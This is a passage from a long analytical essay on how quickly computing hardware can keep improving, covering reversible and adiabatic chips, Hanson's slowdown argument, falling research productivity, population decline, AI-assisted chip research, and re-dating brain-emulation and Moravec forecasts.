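E = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

If the voltage takes 20 times RC to rise, the loss is a twentieth of CV², or a tenth of what sudden charging wastes. Doubling the rise time halves the loss. When the voltage falls, the charge flows back into the power supply, which can reuse it.

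Reversible logic could be useful decades before chips reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An adiabatic circuit can return charge to the supply in an orderly way only if the information that produced the charge still exists. If a gate has lost that information, it dumps its charge suddenly and loses the full CV². Thornton puts ordinary switching energy at about a million times Landauer's limit.

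Slowing a circuit down saves energy only up to a point. Real circuits lose a fixed amount of energy on each cycle at any speed, and they leak current for as long as the cycle lasts. The leakage loss grows in proportion to the cycle time while the adiabatic loss shrinks, so every circuit has a speed below which slowing it further raises the energy used per operation. Most adiabatic circuits also need about twice as many transistors as ordinary ones, because they carry each signal as a complementary pair. They need a power supply that ramps up and down efficiently too, since losses in the supply can otherwise cancel the energy saved in the logic.

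### Deriving Hanson's reversibility slowdown

Eight months after his original post, Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, worked out how fast people should run such hardware. Suppose they buy N processors, each at a price p per unit of time, and run them at speed s. The energy per operation is proportional to s, and each processor performs s operations per unit of time, so the energy bill for each processor is qs², where the coefficient q covers both the circuit's losses and the price of energy and cooling. Together the processors perform Ns operations at a cost of pN + qNs², which makes the cost per operation

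c = p/s + qs

Running faster lowers the hardware cost, p/s, but raises the cost of energy and cooling, qs. The total is lowest where its derivative, −p/s² + q, is zero, which gives a speed of s = √(p/q) and a total cost of 2√(pq). At that speed the two costs are equal, so half the budget goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling. Hanson concluded that pipes for cooling fluid would take up roughly half of the space in a city full of computers.

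The square root causes the slowdown. If hardware becomes four times cheaper and q stays the same, the best speed halves. Buyers then need twice as many processors for the same work, but each costs a quarter as much, so hardware spending halves. Energy spending also halves because each operation uses half the energy. Computing therefore becomes only twice as cheap, which means useful gains come at half the rate of raw hardware gains, a slowdown factor of two. This fits Hanson's estimate for brain emulation, which avoids most of the slowdown from parallel and stacked chips but not this one.

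The slowdown is a factor of two if q does not improve at all. Lower resistance, capacitance or voltage would reduce q, as would cheaper electricity. Computing per dollar improves at the average of the rates at which p and q improve. If p halves every two years and q every 2.7 years, computing per dollar doubles about every 2.3 years, a slowdown factor of only 1.15.

If q stays fixed, however, getting 25 useful doublings from cheaper hardware alone takes 50 doublings in p, and the best speed falls by a factor of 34 million. A processor that started at one billion steps per second would end at about 30 steps per second. Leakage would make operation wasteful long before it became that slow. A program that must work through its steps in order would also run far more slowly than it does today, as would an emulation of a single brain. Hanson's factor of two can therefore hold for a few decades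 of cheaper hardware without better circuits, but probably not for the whole target.

By the same formula, data centers have little reason to slow their chips now. With the H100 figures, running two chips at half speed instead of one at full speed would add $30,000 in hardware and save only about $1,500 in electricity, even if it halved the energy per operation. Slowing down would save money only once electricity costs more than hardware.

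### Ice River and the work of 2026

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reversible chips in the 1990s but lost support because ordinary chips were still improving quickly. One of them, Michael Frank, later built a research group at Sandia National Laboratories. While there, he argued in *Reversible Computing* (2021) that ordinary computing was approaching hard thermodynamic limits. He now works at Vaire Computing, a London company trying to make reversible chips commercially.

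Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply whose voltage swings back and forth like a pendulum. In August 2025 it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit on the chip. If this is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy use, the saving is 29 percent, which agrees with the Science News figure. An array of capacitors, which stores charge but computes nothing, reached a factor of 1.77, or a 44 percent saving on the same assumption. In May 2025, Vaire had said that early tests of its components showed it could halve the electricity used for many computations (Kahn 2025).

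A saving of 30 percent is half a doubling, or one equivalent year of progress. Some savings of this kind reached the market much earlier. Demaine and colleagues report that since 2012 AMD's processors have used a clock circuit that recycles energy, cutting total energy use by 24 percent. Ice River was made on a 22-nanometer process, the leading generation when Hanson wrote his post. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple and unoptimized, and that the second would aim for competitive performance, power and area. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. It also mentions theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain over irreversible chips, which would be 12 doublings.

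Outside engineers are interested but expect slow progress. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but has "a challenge ahead." Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Adiabatic chips are slow. Their lower heat lets designers compensate by packing more of them together, but this raises the cost. According to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*, the test is unlikely to persuade the operators of large data centers to invest. Vaire says it believes all computing will be reversible within 15 years. For that to happen by about 2041, either electricity would have to become a much larger part of computing costs, or reversible chips would have to become nearly as fast and cheap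 as ordinary ones.

AI is the most promising use of reversible computing because so much of its arithmetic can run in parallel on many slow processors. Thornton likewise thinks adiabatic circuits are unlikely to replace general-purpose processors and suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, with ordinary logic controlling them.

Research in 2026 covers several of the missing pieces:

- **Newer transistors.** *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulates adiabatic circuits in a 16-nanometer process. They use up to about five times less energy than ordinary ones, but only at reduced speeds and raised voltages. Replacing an ideal power supply with a more realistic one changed the energy of the simplest gate by less than 2 percent at 3 gigahertz.
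- **Better energy recycling.** *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. If this carried over to a whole computer, it would be worth almost five doublings.
- **Design software.** Engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's program, RENESIS, converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and tries to minimize their energy. On circuits that he had kept aside for testing, further optimization typically cut the energy by 9 percent compared with the program's default output.
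- **Different physics.** Loss proposes storing bits in the spins of individual particles in a semiconductor at 4 kelvin. In simulations, a Toffoli gate takes 172 nanoseconds and gives the wrong result up to 0.5 percent of the time, so it would need heavy error correction. Before the costs of error correction and control electronics, and after paying for cooling, the gate would use about 100 times less energy than an ordinary one, or 30,000 times less with improved devices.

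Much of this progress has been in simulation, and Ice River's measured saving is tiny compared with the theoretical savings. The evidence shows that reversible chips can save energy, but not yet at a cost anyone would pay. They should carry little weight in forecasts of computing per dollar for the next two decades, but a great deal after that, because ordinary chips cannot supply 25 doublings at present electricity prices.

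### The far limits

Physics allows much faster computers than any known engineering could build. Sandberg (2018) concluded that current processing speeds are far from the physical limits, although signals already travel about as fast as they can.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper limit on how fast a kilogram of matter could compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would give 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A modern AI chip performs around 10¹⁵, which is almost 120 doublings below that limit. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of extremely hot radiation, and nobody knows how to build or control one. But if users get only a quarter of the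 gains in the parts, the parts would need 100 doublings, which would take them most of the way to Lloyd's limit.

In 2004 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than about 600 years anywhere in the universe. Their limit comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe, because of which any civilization can reach and use only a finite amount of energy, however long it lasts.

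## Who will do the research: rising costs, shrinking populations and AI

Every path to 25 doublings, whether through stacked chips or reversible logic, needs people to develop it. Hanson assumed that companies would keep paying for this work for two hundred years. Over the past half century, they have had to pay for far more of it just to keep Moore's law steady.

### The cost of keeping Moore's law steady

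In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They treat the growth rate of any technology as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, so if growth is steady while the number of researchers rises, their productivity must be falling.

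In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe how they counted researchers. They collected the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide and divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. The method corrects for the general rise in pay. It also allows for companies running out of talented people, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

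"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year for chip density, which doubles the number of transistors every two years. This rate is continuously compounded and equals an increase of 41 percent from one year to the next. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014 as in 1971.

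The figure depends on which spending counts as chip research. In 1970 three quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, research effort rose only 8-fold and productivity fell by 4.8 percent a year. Under their broadest count, effort rose 26-fold and productivity fell by 7.6 percent a year. Leaving out companies that have since disappeared would exaggerate the increase, so they included early leaders such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Chip designers also borrow ideas from other fields, which makes them look more productive, so borrowing cannot explain the decline.

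Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that the result should surprise nobody. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, the same 25 doublings as on the steady trajectory. The post uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers, and sees no reason to expect the step from 32 million to 64 million to be as easy as the first doubling. This is a fair complaint about economic models that treat exponential growth as natural, but it doesn't change a forecast, because the next doubling takes the same amount of research whether or not economists should have expected the rising difficulty.

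More money could reverse the part of the recent slowdown caused by rising research costs, but not the part caused by physics, so it would help to know how large each part is. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* (Eroom is Moore spelled backwards) argues that research effort could not keep growing at the old pace, and that this must explain a large part of the slowdown in computing. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, concludes more cautiously that physical limits and growing costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to separate.

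### How much research 25 doublings would take

Bloom and colleagues suggest an equation that fits both the steady growth and the falling productivity:

(dA/dt) / A = αA^(−β) × S

Here A is the density of chips, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers sustains exponential growth. If β is positive, that same number achieves a smaller percentage gain each year as A rises, and steady growth requires S to grow at β times the growth rate of A.

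Research productivity in chips fell about 7 percent a year while chip density grew 35 percent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β above 3 for the US economy as a whole, so diminishing returns are much milder in chip research than in research generally. Productivity in chip research fell so quickly because the industry kept adding researchers, which Bloom and colleagues think was worthwhile because so many other industries use better chips.

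The equation can be run forward from 2013 as an illustration. It is not a forecast, since it stretches an exponent measured over 43 years across two centuries. If research effort stays at its 2013 level, the equation has the solution

A(t) = A₀(1 + 0.07t)⁵

where A₀ is the density in 2013 and 0.07 is β times the growth rate. This is the less-than-exponential growth that Groth and colleagues studied, with a damping coefficient of 0.2. In equivalent years, the total after t years is

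ln(1 + 0.07t) / 0.07

The slowdown factor is 1 + 0.07t, where t is the number of years since 2013, so it would pass Hanson's limit of four in 2056 and reach 15 by 2213. Over those 200 years, hardware would make about 39 years' worth of Moore's law progress. It would take about 460 years to make 50 years' worth.

Each doubling takes about 15 percent more research than the one before, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. If research effort stays at its 2013 level, the first doubling takes a little over two years and the 25th takes about 59 years.

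A little growth in research effort changes the answer. If effort grows by 1 percent a year, 200 years bring about 55 equivalent years, and the target arrives after about 172 years. Density growth then slows toward 5 percent a year, a seventh of the old rate. The slowdown factor stays below four until about 2082, well after the half century that Hanson's limit covers. His conclusion would therefore hold, even though progress eventually slowed by much more than he allowed for.

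In this equation, only the total amount of research matters, not when people do it. Twenty-five doublings take about 459 years' worth of work at the 2013 level. Finishing in fifty years would require effort to grow 7 percent a year and end up 33 times as large, while finishing in two hundred would require an average of only 2.3 times the 2013 effort. The total is still large compared with all the chip research from 1971 to 2014, which adds up to only about 14 years' worth at the 2014 level.

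These results depend on how past effort is measured. With the narrow count, in which productivity fell 4.8 percent a year, constant effort yields 49 equivalent years by 2213, just short of the target. With the broad count, it yields 37, and reaching 50 takes about 575 years. Bloom and colleagues also tried allowing for duplicated work, by assuming that twice as many researchers find only 68 percent more ideas. In that case, part of the past increase in effort was wasted, and ideas have been getting harder to find more slowly than the main estimate implies. Constant effort then yields about 47 equivalent years.

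The equation is optimistic for two reasons. It has no upper limit, although ordinary chips have physical room for fewer than half of the 25 doublings in energy efficiency. It also describes only transistor density, so it leaves out any gap between better parts and useful gains, which would slow progress further.

The Intel chief executive's remark allows a rough check on the years since 2013. Made about a decade later, it implies a slowdown factor of 1.5, which the equation produces if research effort grew by about 1.5 percent a year. If chip companies increased their research much faster than that, as they had for decades, then ideas are now getting harder to find faster than a β of 0.2 implies.

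### Hanson's innovation pause

Even slow growth in research effort may be hard to sustain if the population falls. Hanson himself later made this argument about innovation in general, in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. He notes that growth has been roughly exponential for a long time. People try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, which should slow growth, but a richer world with better technology can pursue more ideas, which should speed it up. Hanson infers that the two effects roughly cancel, so that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy.

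Fertility is falling, and Hanson expects the world's population to peak and then decline, and the economy to shrink with it. If the economy shrinks to half its peak, innovation should fall to half its peak rate or less. A shrinking economy would also lose economies of scale. Firms that once accepted high fixed costs to get low unit costs would have to accept higher unit costs to reduce their fixed costs, and people would patch complex systems instead of replacing them.

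In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he estimated how much innovation remains before this happens. He assumed that the economy keeps growing at its recent pace until it abruptly starts to shrink, and that total innovation is proportional to total production. If production halves every H years from the peak onward, the total produced from then on, over an infinite future, is H/ln 2 times the annual production at the peak. An economy that instead kept doubling every D years would produce (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) in T years. Setting the two equal gives

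T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

The whole decline therefore brings as much innovation as T more years of ordinary growth.

Hanson put D at 23.9 years and the peak about 30 years away. For H he used the rate at which population would fall, with generations of 30 years. At 1.48 children per woman, population halves every 60 years. T is then 43 years, and adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation, as much as steady growth would bring by about 2097. At 1.68 children the halving time is 120 years and the total is 92 years' worth. At 1.05 children it is 30 years and the total is 58. (South Korea and Hong Kong are already below 0.8.)

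The result is hard to reconcile with his prediction about hardware. If each of these years of innovation brings only a quarter of the old gain in computing, as at the limit of his 2013 estimate, the total is between 15 and 23 equivalent years, far short of 50. Counting the decade after 2013 at full speed raises it to at most about 34. In the case with 73 years' worth of innovation, hardware would reach the target only if it slowed by an average factor of no more than about 1.7. Hanson's milder factor of two for brain emulation gives between 29 and 46 equivalent years, which is also too few, though adding the decade after 2013 brings the best case to about 50.

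Hanson sees one way growth could continue: machines could replace the missing workers if people build cheap enough human-level AI before the decline goes too far. He thought this would be "quite a challenge".

### Replies to the population argument

A reader of *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* pointed out that a smaller economy would still innovate, but more slowly. Similarly, Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, expects progress to slow considerably but to continue as long as there are people.

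The reader is right about any particular year, but if the economy keeps halving at regular intervals, total future innovation is finite, just as total hardware progress is when its rate keeps halving. Hanson added a version of this point to his post. He also cited a model by Chad Jones, one of the economists who measured chip research, in which an exponentially falling population makes the growth rate of technology fall exponentially too. So who is right depends on whether population keeps falling for centuries or levels off. If it levels off, innovation continues at a lower rate and the total has no fixed limit. Hanson accepts that innovation would resume if fertility rose again, but thinks this might take many centuries.

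Other replies question the link between population and innovation. One reader of *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* argued that, historically, innovation has allowed population to grow more than population growth has driven innovation. The reader also thought that innovators with much better institutional support could achieve more than they do today, even with a tenth of the people in the world. Hanson replied that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation, without much success. The disagreement is hard to settle from the historical record because population, wealth and technology grew together during the period it covers.

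Kenny thinks the existing population has unused talent, because many educated people never get the opportunity to innovate. He argues that reducing discrimination around the world could extend the era of fast progress. He also lists reasons for pessimism besides the number of researchers. Researchers are getting older, need longer training to reach the frontier, and spend more of their effort coordinating with others.

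For chips, the most important reply is that their researchers are a small part of the workforce. Research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years mainly because the industry took a larger share of the world's skilled workers, and it could do so again even while the total number of workers fell. The equation of Bloom and colleagues gives the size of the increase needed. For the declining cases, the table assumes that chip research keeps a fixed share of a workforce that stays level until 2054 and then shrinks at one of Hanson's three rates.

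| Research effort from 2013 | Slowdown factor in 2063 | Equivalent years by 2213 | Calendar years to reach 50 equivalent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 7% a year | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Grows 1% a year | 3.4 | 55 | 172 |
| Constant | 4.5 | 39 | 459 |
| Constant to 2054, then halves every 120 years | 4.7 | 34 | never |
| Constant to 2054, then halves every 60 years | 5.0 | 31 | never |
| Constant to 2054, then halves every 30 years | 5.5 | 27 | never |

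If the industry's share of the workforce stays fixed, a shrinking population prevents hardware from ever reaching the target. When the workforce halves every 60 years, the industry does about 114 years' worth of research at the 2013 level by 2213, a quarter of the 459 it needs. Quadrupling its share of the workforce would make up the difference. The industry has already increased its share by more than that, so population decline alone is weaker evidence against Hanson's 200 years than his own later posts suggest. But someone must want the last few doublings enough to pay for them. Even with four times the 2013 share from the start, progress would eventually slow to a small fraction of the old rate, and investors would be paying for researchers who took decades to deliver each doubling.

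### AI as a source of research

AI could do the research that a smaller workforce cannot. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the first, AI improves AI software, which does not directly improve hardware, while the other two concern chips.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the intellectual work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). The AI designs better chips, and AI running on those chips can do more research. In the chip production loop, robots take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running factories. This mostly increases the number of chips, though it would also make each one cheaper if robots cost less than the people they replace.

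The chip technology loop takes longer than the software loop. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. Putting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Forethought also expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. Experienced engineers pass much of the knowledge on to apprentices, and it isn't in any data that an AI company could train on. The tasks are also more varied, and engineers can check many results only through physical experiments.

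A loop speeds up if doubling the research more than doubles the technology, because the improved technology then provides enough additional research to make the next doubling faster. Forethought reports that doubling all inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, which agrees with a β of 0.2, since 1/0.2 is five. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as people, and AI would add only thinking, so Forethought expects fewer than five doublings, but probably still more than one. Its probability estimates are rough judgments about systems that do not exist yet. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict, it gives the chip technology loop about a 65 percent chance of being able to sustain accelerating progress by itself, or 75 percent in combination with the software loop. It gives the production loop 80 percent,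 because twice as many robots should be able to build at least twice as many factories.

In the equation of Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of density makes the next one take 15 percent more research. If a doubling of computing also doubled the amount of AI research, the supply of research would grow much faster than the amount needed. Taken literally, with AI research starting at the level of the 2013 human effort, the equation produces infinite computing in under four years. That cannot happen, so in practice the pace would depend on experiments, factories and physical limits. Because of these limits, a large supply of AI researchers could shorten the two hundred years a great deal, but not to four.

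Hanson's conclusion requires far less than an accelerating loop. If the workforce halves every 60 years, AI would have to make chip researchers only about four times as productive, on average over the two centuries, for hardware to achieve 25 doublings by 2213. Lags of a few years hardly matter on that scale. Whether AI can do the experimental and manufacturing work matters more, because that work would otherwise become the bottleneck, like the serial part of a program in Amdahl's law.

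The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is already speeding up research is mixed, and most of it comes from AI companies' work on their own models. In October, Google DeepMind published a safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and its own increased investment.

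In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The trend measured in the October report deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview, but the two are compatible. Chip makers multiplied their research effort by 18 and got the same steady growth as before, because each doubling had become harder. AI could likewise be contributing a lot at Google DeepMind while the overall pace stays the same.

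Neither statement is about chip research, where experiments are slower and an AI system cannot test most of its ideas by running code. It is too early to count on AI for faster hardware in the next few years. Over two centuries, though, assuming that AI never raises research effort fourfold is a stronger assumption than assuming that it eventually does.

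## Turning a slower rate into later dates

People who forecast AI often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at about its usual rate, as Grace notes in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (2017). Forecasts of brain emulation have relied on the same assumption. If progress slows, the rest of such a forecast may still be sound, and a reader can correct its date by working out when hardware will reach the level the forecaster assumed.

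### The correction in four steps

1. State the threshold in doublings. Divide the performance that the task needs by the performance available on a known date, and take the logarithm to base 2.
2. Choose the measure that limits the task, such as arithmetic per dollar, memory bandwidth or the speed of a single processor.
3. Lay out a path of slowdown factors for that measure.
4. Add up the equivalent years along the path until they reach twice the number of doublings.

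A thousandfold improvement is almost exactly ten doublings, which take 20 years at the old rate of one doubling every two years. They would take 40 years at half that rate and 80 at a quarter. If the old rate instead lasts ten more years, then halves for ten years, then falls to a quarter of its original value, the improvement takes 40 years. The first two decades bring as much progress as 15 years at the old rate, and the remaining five years' worth takes another 20.

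Even without a slowdown, projected dates depend on how progress is measured. AI Impacts reports that since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years, but decimal arithmetic per dollar only every 7.7 years. At those rates, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 years by the first measure and about 23 by the second.

The slowdown factors also have to be measured against the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, whatever rate the forecaster used. If a forecaster assumed that computing doubles every year, a return to doubling every two years doubles the wait, even though it is no slowdown relative to Moore's law.

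### Re-dating the brain emulation roadmap

In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power an emulation would need at several levels of detail. They then extrapolated hardware prices to find the first year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to run the emulation in real time.

Their electrophysiology level divides each of 100 billion neurons into about 10,000 small compartments and tracks the electrical state of each one. With 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step and 10,000 steps a second, this takes 10²² operations per second. A simpler model that treats neurons as units sending pulses to one another takes 10¹⁸, while a more detailed one that also tracks about 100 chemicals in each compartment takes 10²⁵.

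The roadmap dates the electrophysiology level to 2068 based on the trend in ordinary computers, and to 2033 based on the trend in supercomputers. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold per dollar every 6.4 years, or doubling every 1.9 years, which is close to the two-year baseline. Supercomputers were improving tenfold every 3.7 years, or doubling every 1.1 years.

The supercomputer date is too early for the stated budget of $1 million, for which the roadmap's formula gives 2041. The date matches the formula only if the budget buys a machine like Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, which cost about $100 million.

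Suppose both forecasts were still on track in 2013. The one for ordinary computers then had 55 years left, or almost 29 doublings. A slowdown factor of two moves the date from 2068 to 2128, and a factor of four moves it to 2243. The supercomputer forecast had about 25 doublings left. It assumed such fast progress that even a doubling every two years moves the date from 2041 to 2064. A slowdown factor of two moves it to 2115, and a factor of four moves it to 2216.

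A recent price is a better starting point than an old forecast. NVIDIA's H100 chip cost about $30,000 in August 2023 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. At that price, a million dollars bought about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The electrophysiology level needs 300,000 times as much, or 18 doublings.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Roadmap's date, ordinary computers | Doublings left in 2023 | Date at the old rate | At a factor of two | At a factor of four |
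|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 4.9 | 2033 | 2043 | 2063 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 18.2 | 2060 | 2096 | 2169 |
| Electrophysiology and chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 28.2 | 2080 | 2136 | 2249 |

The dates at the old rate are earlier than the roadmap's because AI chips have become cheaper faster than ordinary computers were expected to. They assume that an emulation can use 16-bit numbers and run the chips at their peak speed. If it needs 64-bit numbers, several more doublings are necessary. (The roadmap used 2007 dollars, and adjusting its budget for inflation would bring each date forward by about one equivalent year.)

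Hardware prices are also the wrong measure if electricity costs more than the hardware. On H100s, the electrophysiology model would draw about 7 gigawatts. If ordinary chips become as efficient as Ho and colleagues think possible, it would draw 34 megawatts, which costs about $30 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price of the hardware could therefore fall to $1 million long before anyone can run an emulation on that budget.

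Memory may be an even bigger problem. The roadmap expected that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 10,000 terabytes of memory the electrophysiology level needs, well before it would buy the processors. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized brains are now memory capacity and the links between chips.

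The roadmap found that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve as much. It warned that emulations might have to run on many processors, each with its own memory. The electrophysiology model would have to read 10²⁰ bytes per second to update its whole state 10,000 times a second. Adjusted for inflation, memory bandwidth per dollar on NVIDIA's fastest chips has doubled only about every nine years. If bandwidth limits emulation, the column for a fourfold slowdown is closer to the recent record than the column for the old rate.

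### Moravec's forecast of brain-scale hardware

In 1997, Moravec predicted that home computers would have the processing power of a human brain before 2030, a forecast now old enough to check (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998).

Moravec, a roboticist, based his threshold on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. For memory, he assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He set the price at about $1,000 because he thought such machines would make economic sense only if they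 cost less than people.

Moravec put the computing power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. If that cost roughly $1,000, the remaining gap was 200,000-fold, or 17.6 doublings. He thought performance was doubling every year, which would have closed the gap around 2016. His deadline of 2030 required a doubling only every 1.8 years, so the forecast could still be right even if progress slowed considerably.

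Interim checks gave mixed results. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes a later estimate by Moravec that personal computers in 2008 roughly matched a brain weighing 0.1 gram. A human brain weighs 15,000 times as much, so the computers were still 14 doublings short. Grace (2015) found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, compared with $1 on Moravec's graph, which put hardware only 1.6 doublings behind. The first check measures the speed of a typical personal computer, while the second measures the price of computing.

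By August 2023, $1,000 worth of an H100 performed about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. If an operation counts as one instruction, that is a third of Moravec's threshold. The price-performance of AI chips has more than doubled since then, so his forecast for speed is close to coming true, though in data centers rather than home computers.

Moravec's forecast for memory was far too high. He expected home computers to have 100,000 gigabytes, but they usually have 16 to 32, thousands of times less. Closing that gap would take about 12 doublings, which would last until around 2050 even at the old rate. Moravec had observed that computers had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS throughout their history, and he assumed this would continue. A forecaster who re-dated only processing speed would have missed memory, the slower of the two requirements.

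### How far a trend can miss

Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model can put error bars on forecasts like these. In the model, μ is the yearly trend and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.

A forecaster who estimates μ from the average of m past changes gets a figure with a variance of K²/m. Projecting the estimate τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ, and its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The shocks that arrive over those τ years add a variance of K²τ. The total variance of the forecast error is therefore

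K²(τ + τ²/m)

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives the same formula. For example, if m = 50 and K = 0.2, the standard error at a horizon of 50 years is 2 in natural logarithms, or about 3 doublings. At 200 years it is about 9 doublings. This value of K assumes slightly less noise than Farmer and Lafond measured in transistor prices.

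Farmer and Lafond tested the model on technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They collected 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each one, they pretended to be at a past date, estimated the trend from only five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. To compare technologies, they divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated volatility.

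The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks in neighboring years are related, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. With the correlation that fits best, the standard errors in the example rise from 3 doublings to about 4, and from 9 to about 12.5.

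Their results suggest two further reasons for caution. They found some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few series were long enough to test this. The sample also favors steady progress, because a technology that stopped improving early could fail the significance test and be excluded.

No test of this kind covers 200 years. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less, which would rule out using it for Hanson's full period. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom gave the law little predictive power beyond about 15 years. After that, he argued, forecasters have to look directly at what is physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates. Progress can fall behind a trend or outpace it. Someone who extrapolated from mechanical calculators would have missed the acceleration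 that began during the Second World War.

Some forecasters predict costs from cumulative production instead of time. They use Wright's law, or the experience curve, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 products and technologies and found that it predicted costs about as well as a simple trend over time, because total production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two rules nearly equivalent.

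An experience curve and a trend over time would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose a factory has already made ten years' worth of its current output, and output stays constant. The total doubles after ten years, again after another 20, and again after another 40, so each cost reduction takes twice as long as the last. An experience curve can therefore turn an expected slump in demand into a path of slowdown factors, which a trend over time cannot do. But the forecaster must then predict production too, whereas Lafond and colleagues assumed in their tests that future production was known. The method also works for this purpose only if higher production causes the fall in costs, rather than resulting from it.

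### How errors in performance become errors in dates

If a forecast is off by three doublings, its date is off by six years at the old rate, 12 years if progress is two times slower and 24 years if it is four times slower. An error of nine doublings moves the date by 18 years at the old rate and 72 years at the slowest of these rates. Slower progress therefore makes dates less certain, even if forecasters know just as much about the hardware.

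Uncertainty about the threshold also matters more when progress is slower. The roadmap says that exact requirements hardly matter, since a tenfold increase in complexity adds only about five years. At a slowdown factor of four, it adds 27. Moravec raised his own threshold a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his first estimate of the brain's power, written up in 1974, was 10¹² operations per second and that others thought it "horribly pessimistic." A hundredfold increase adds 13 years at the old rate and 53 at a quarter of it.

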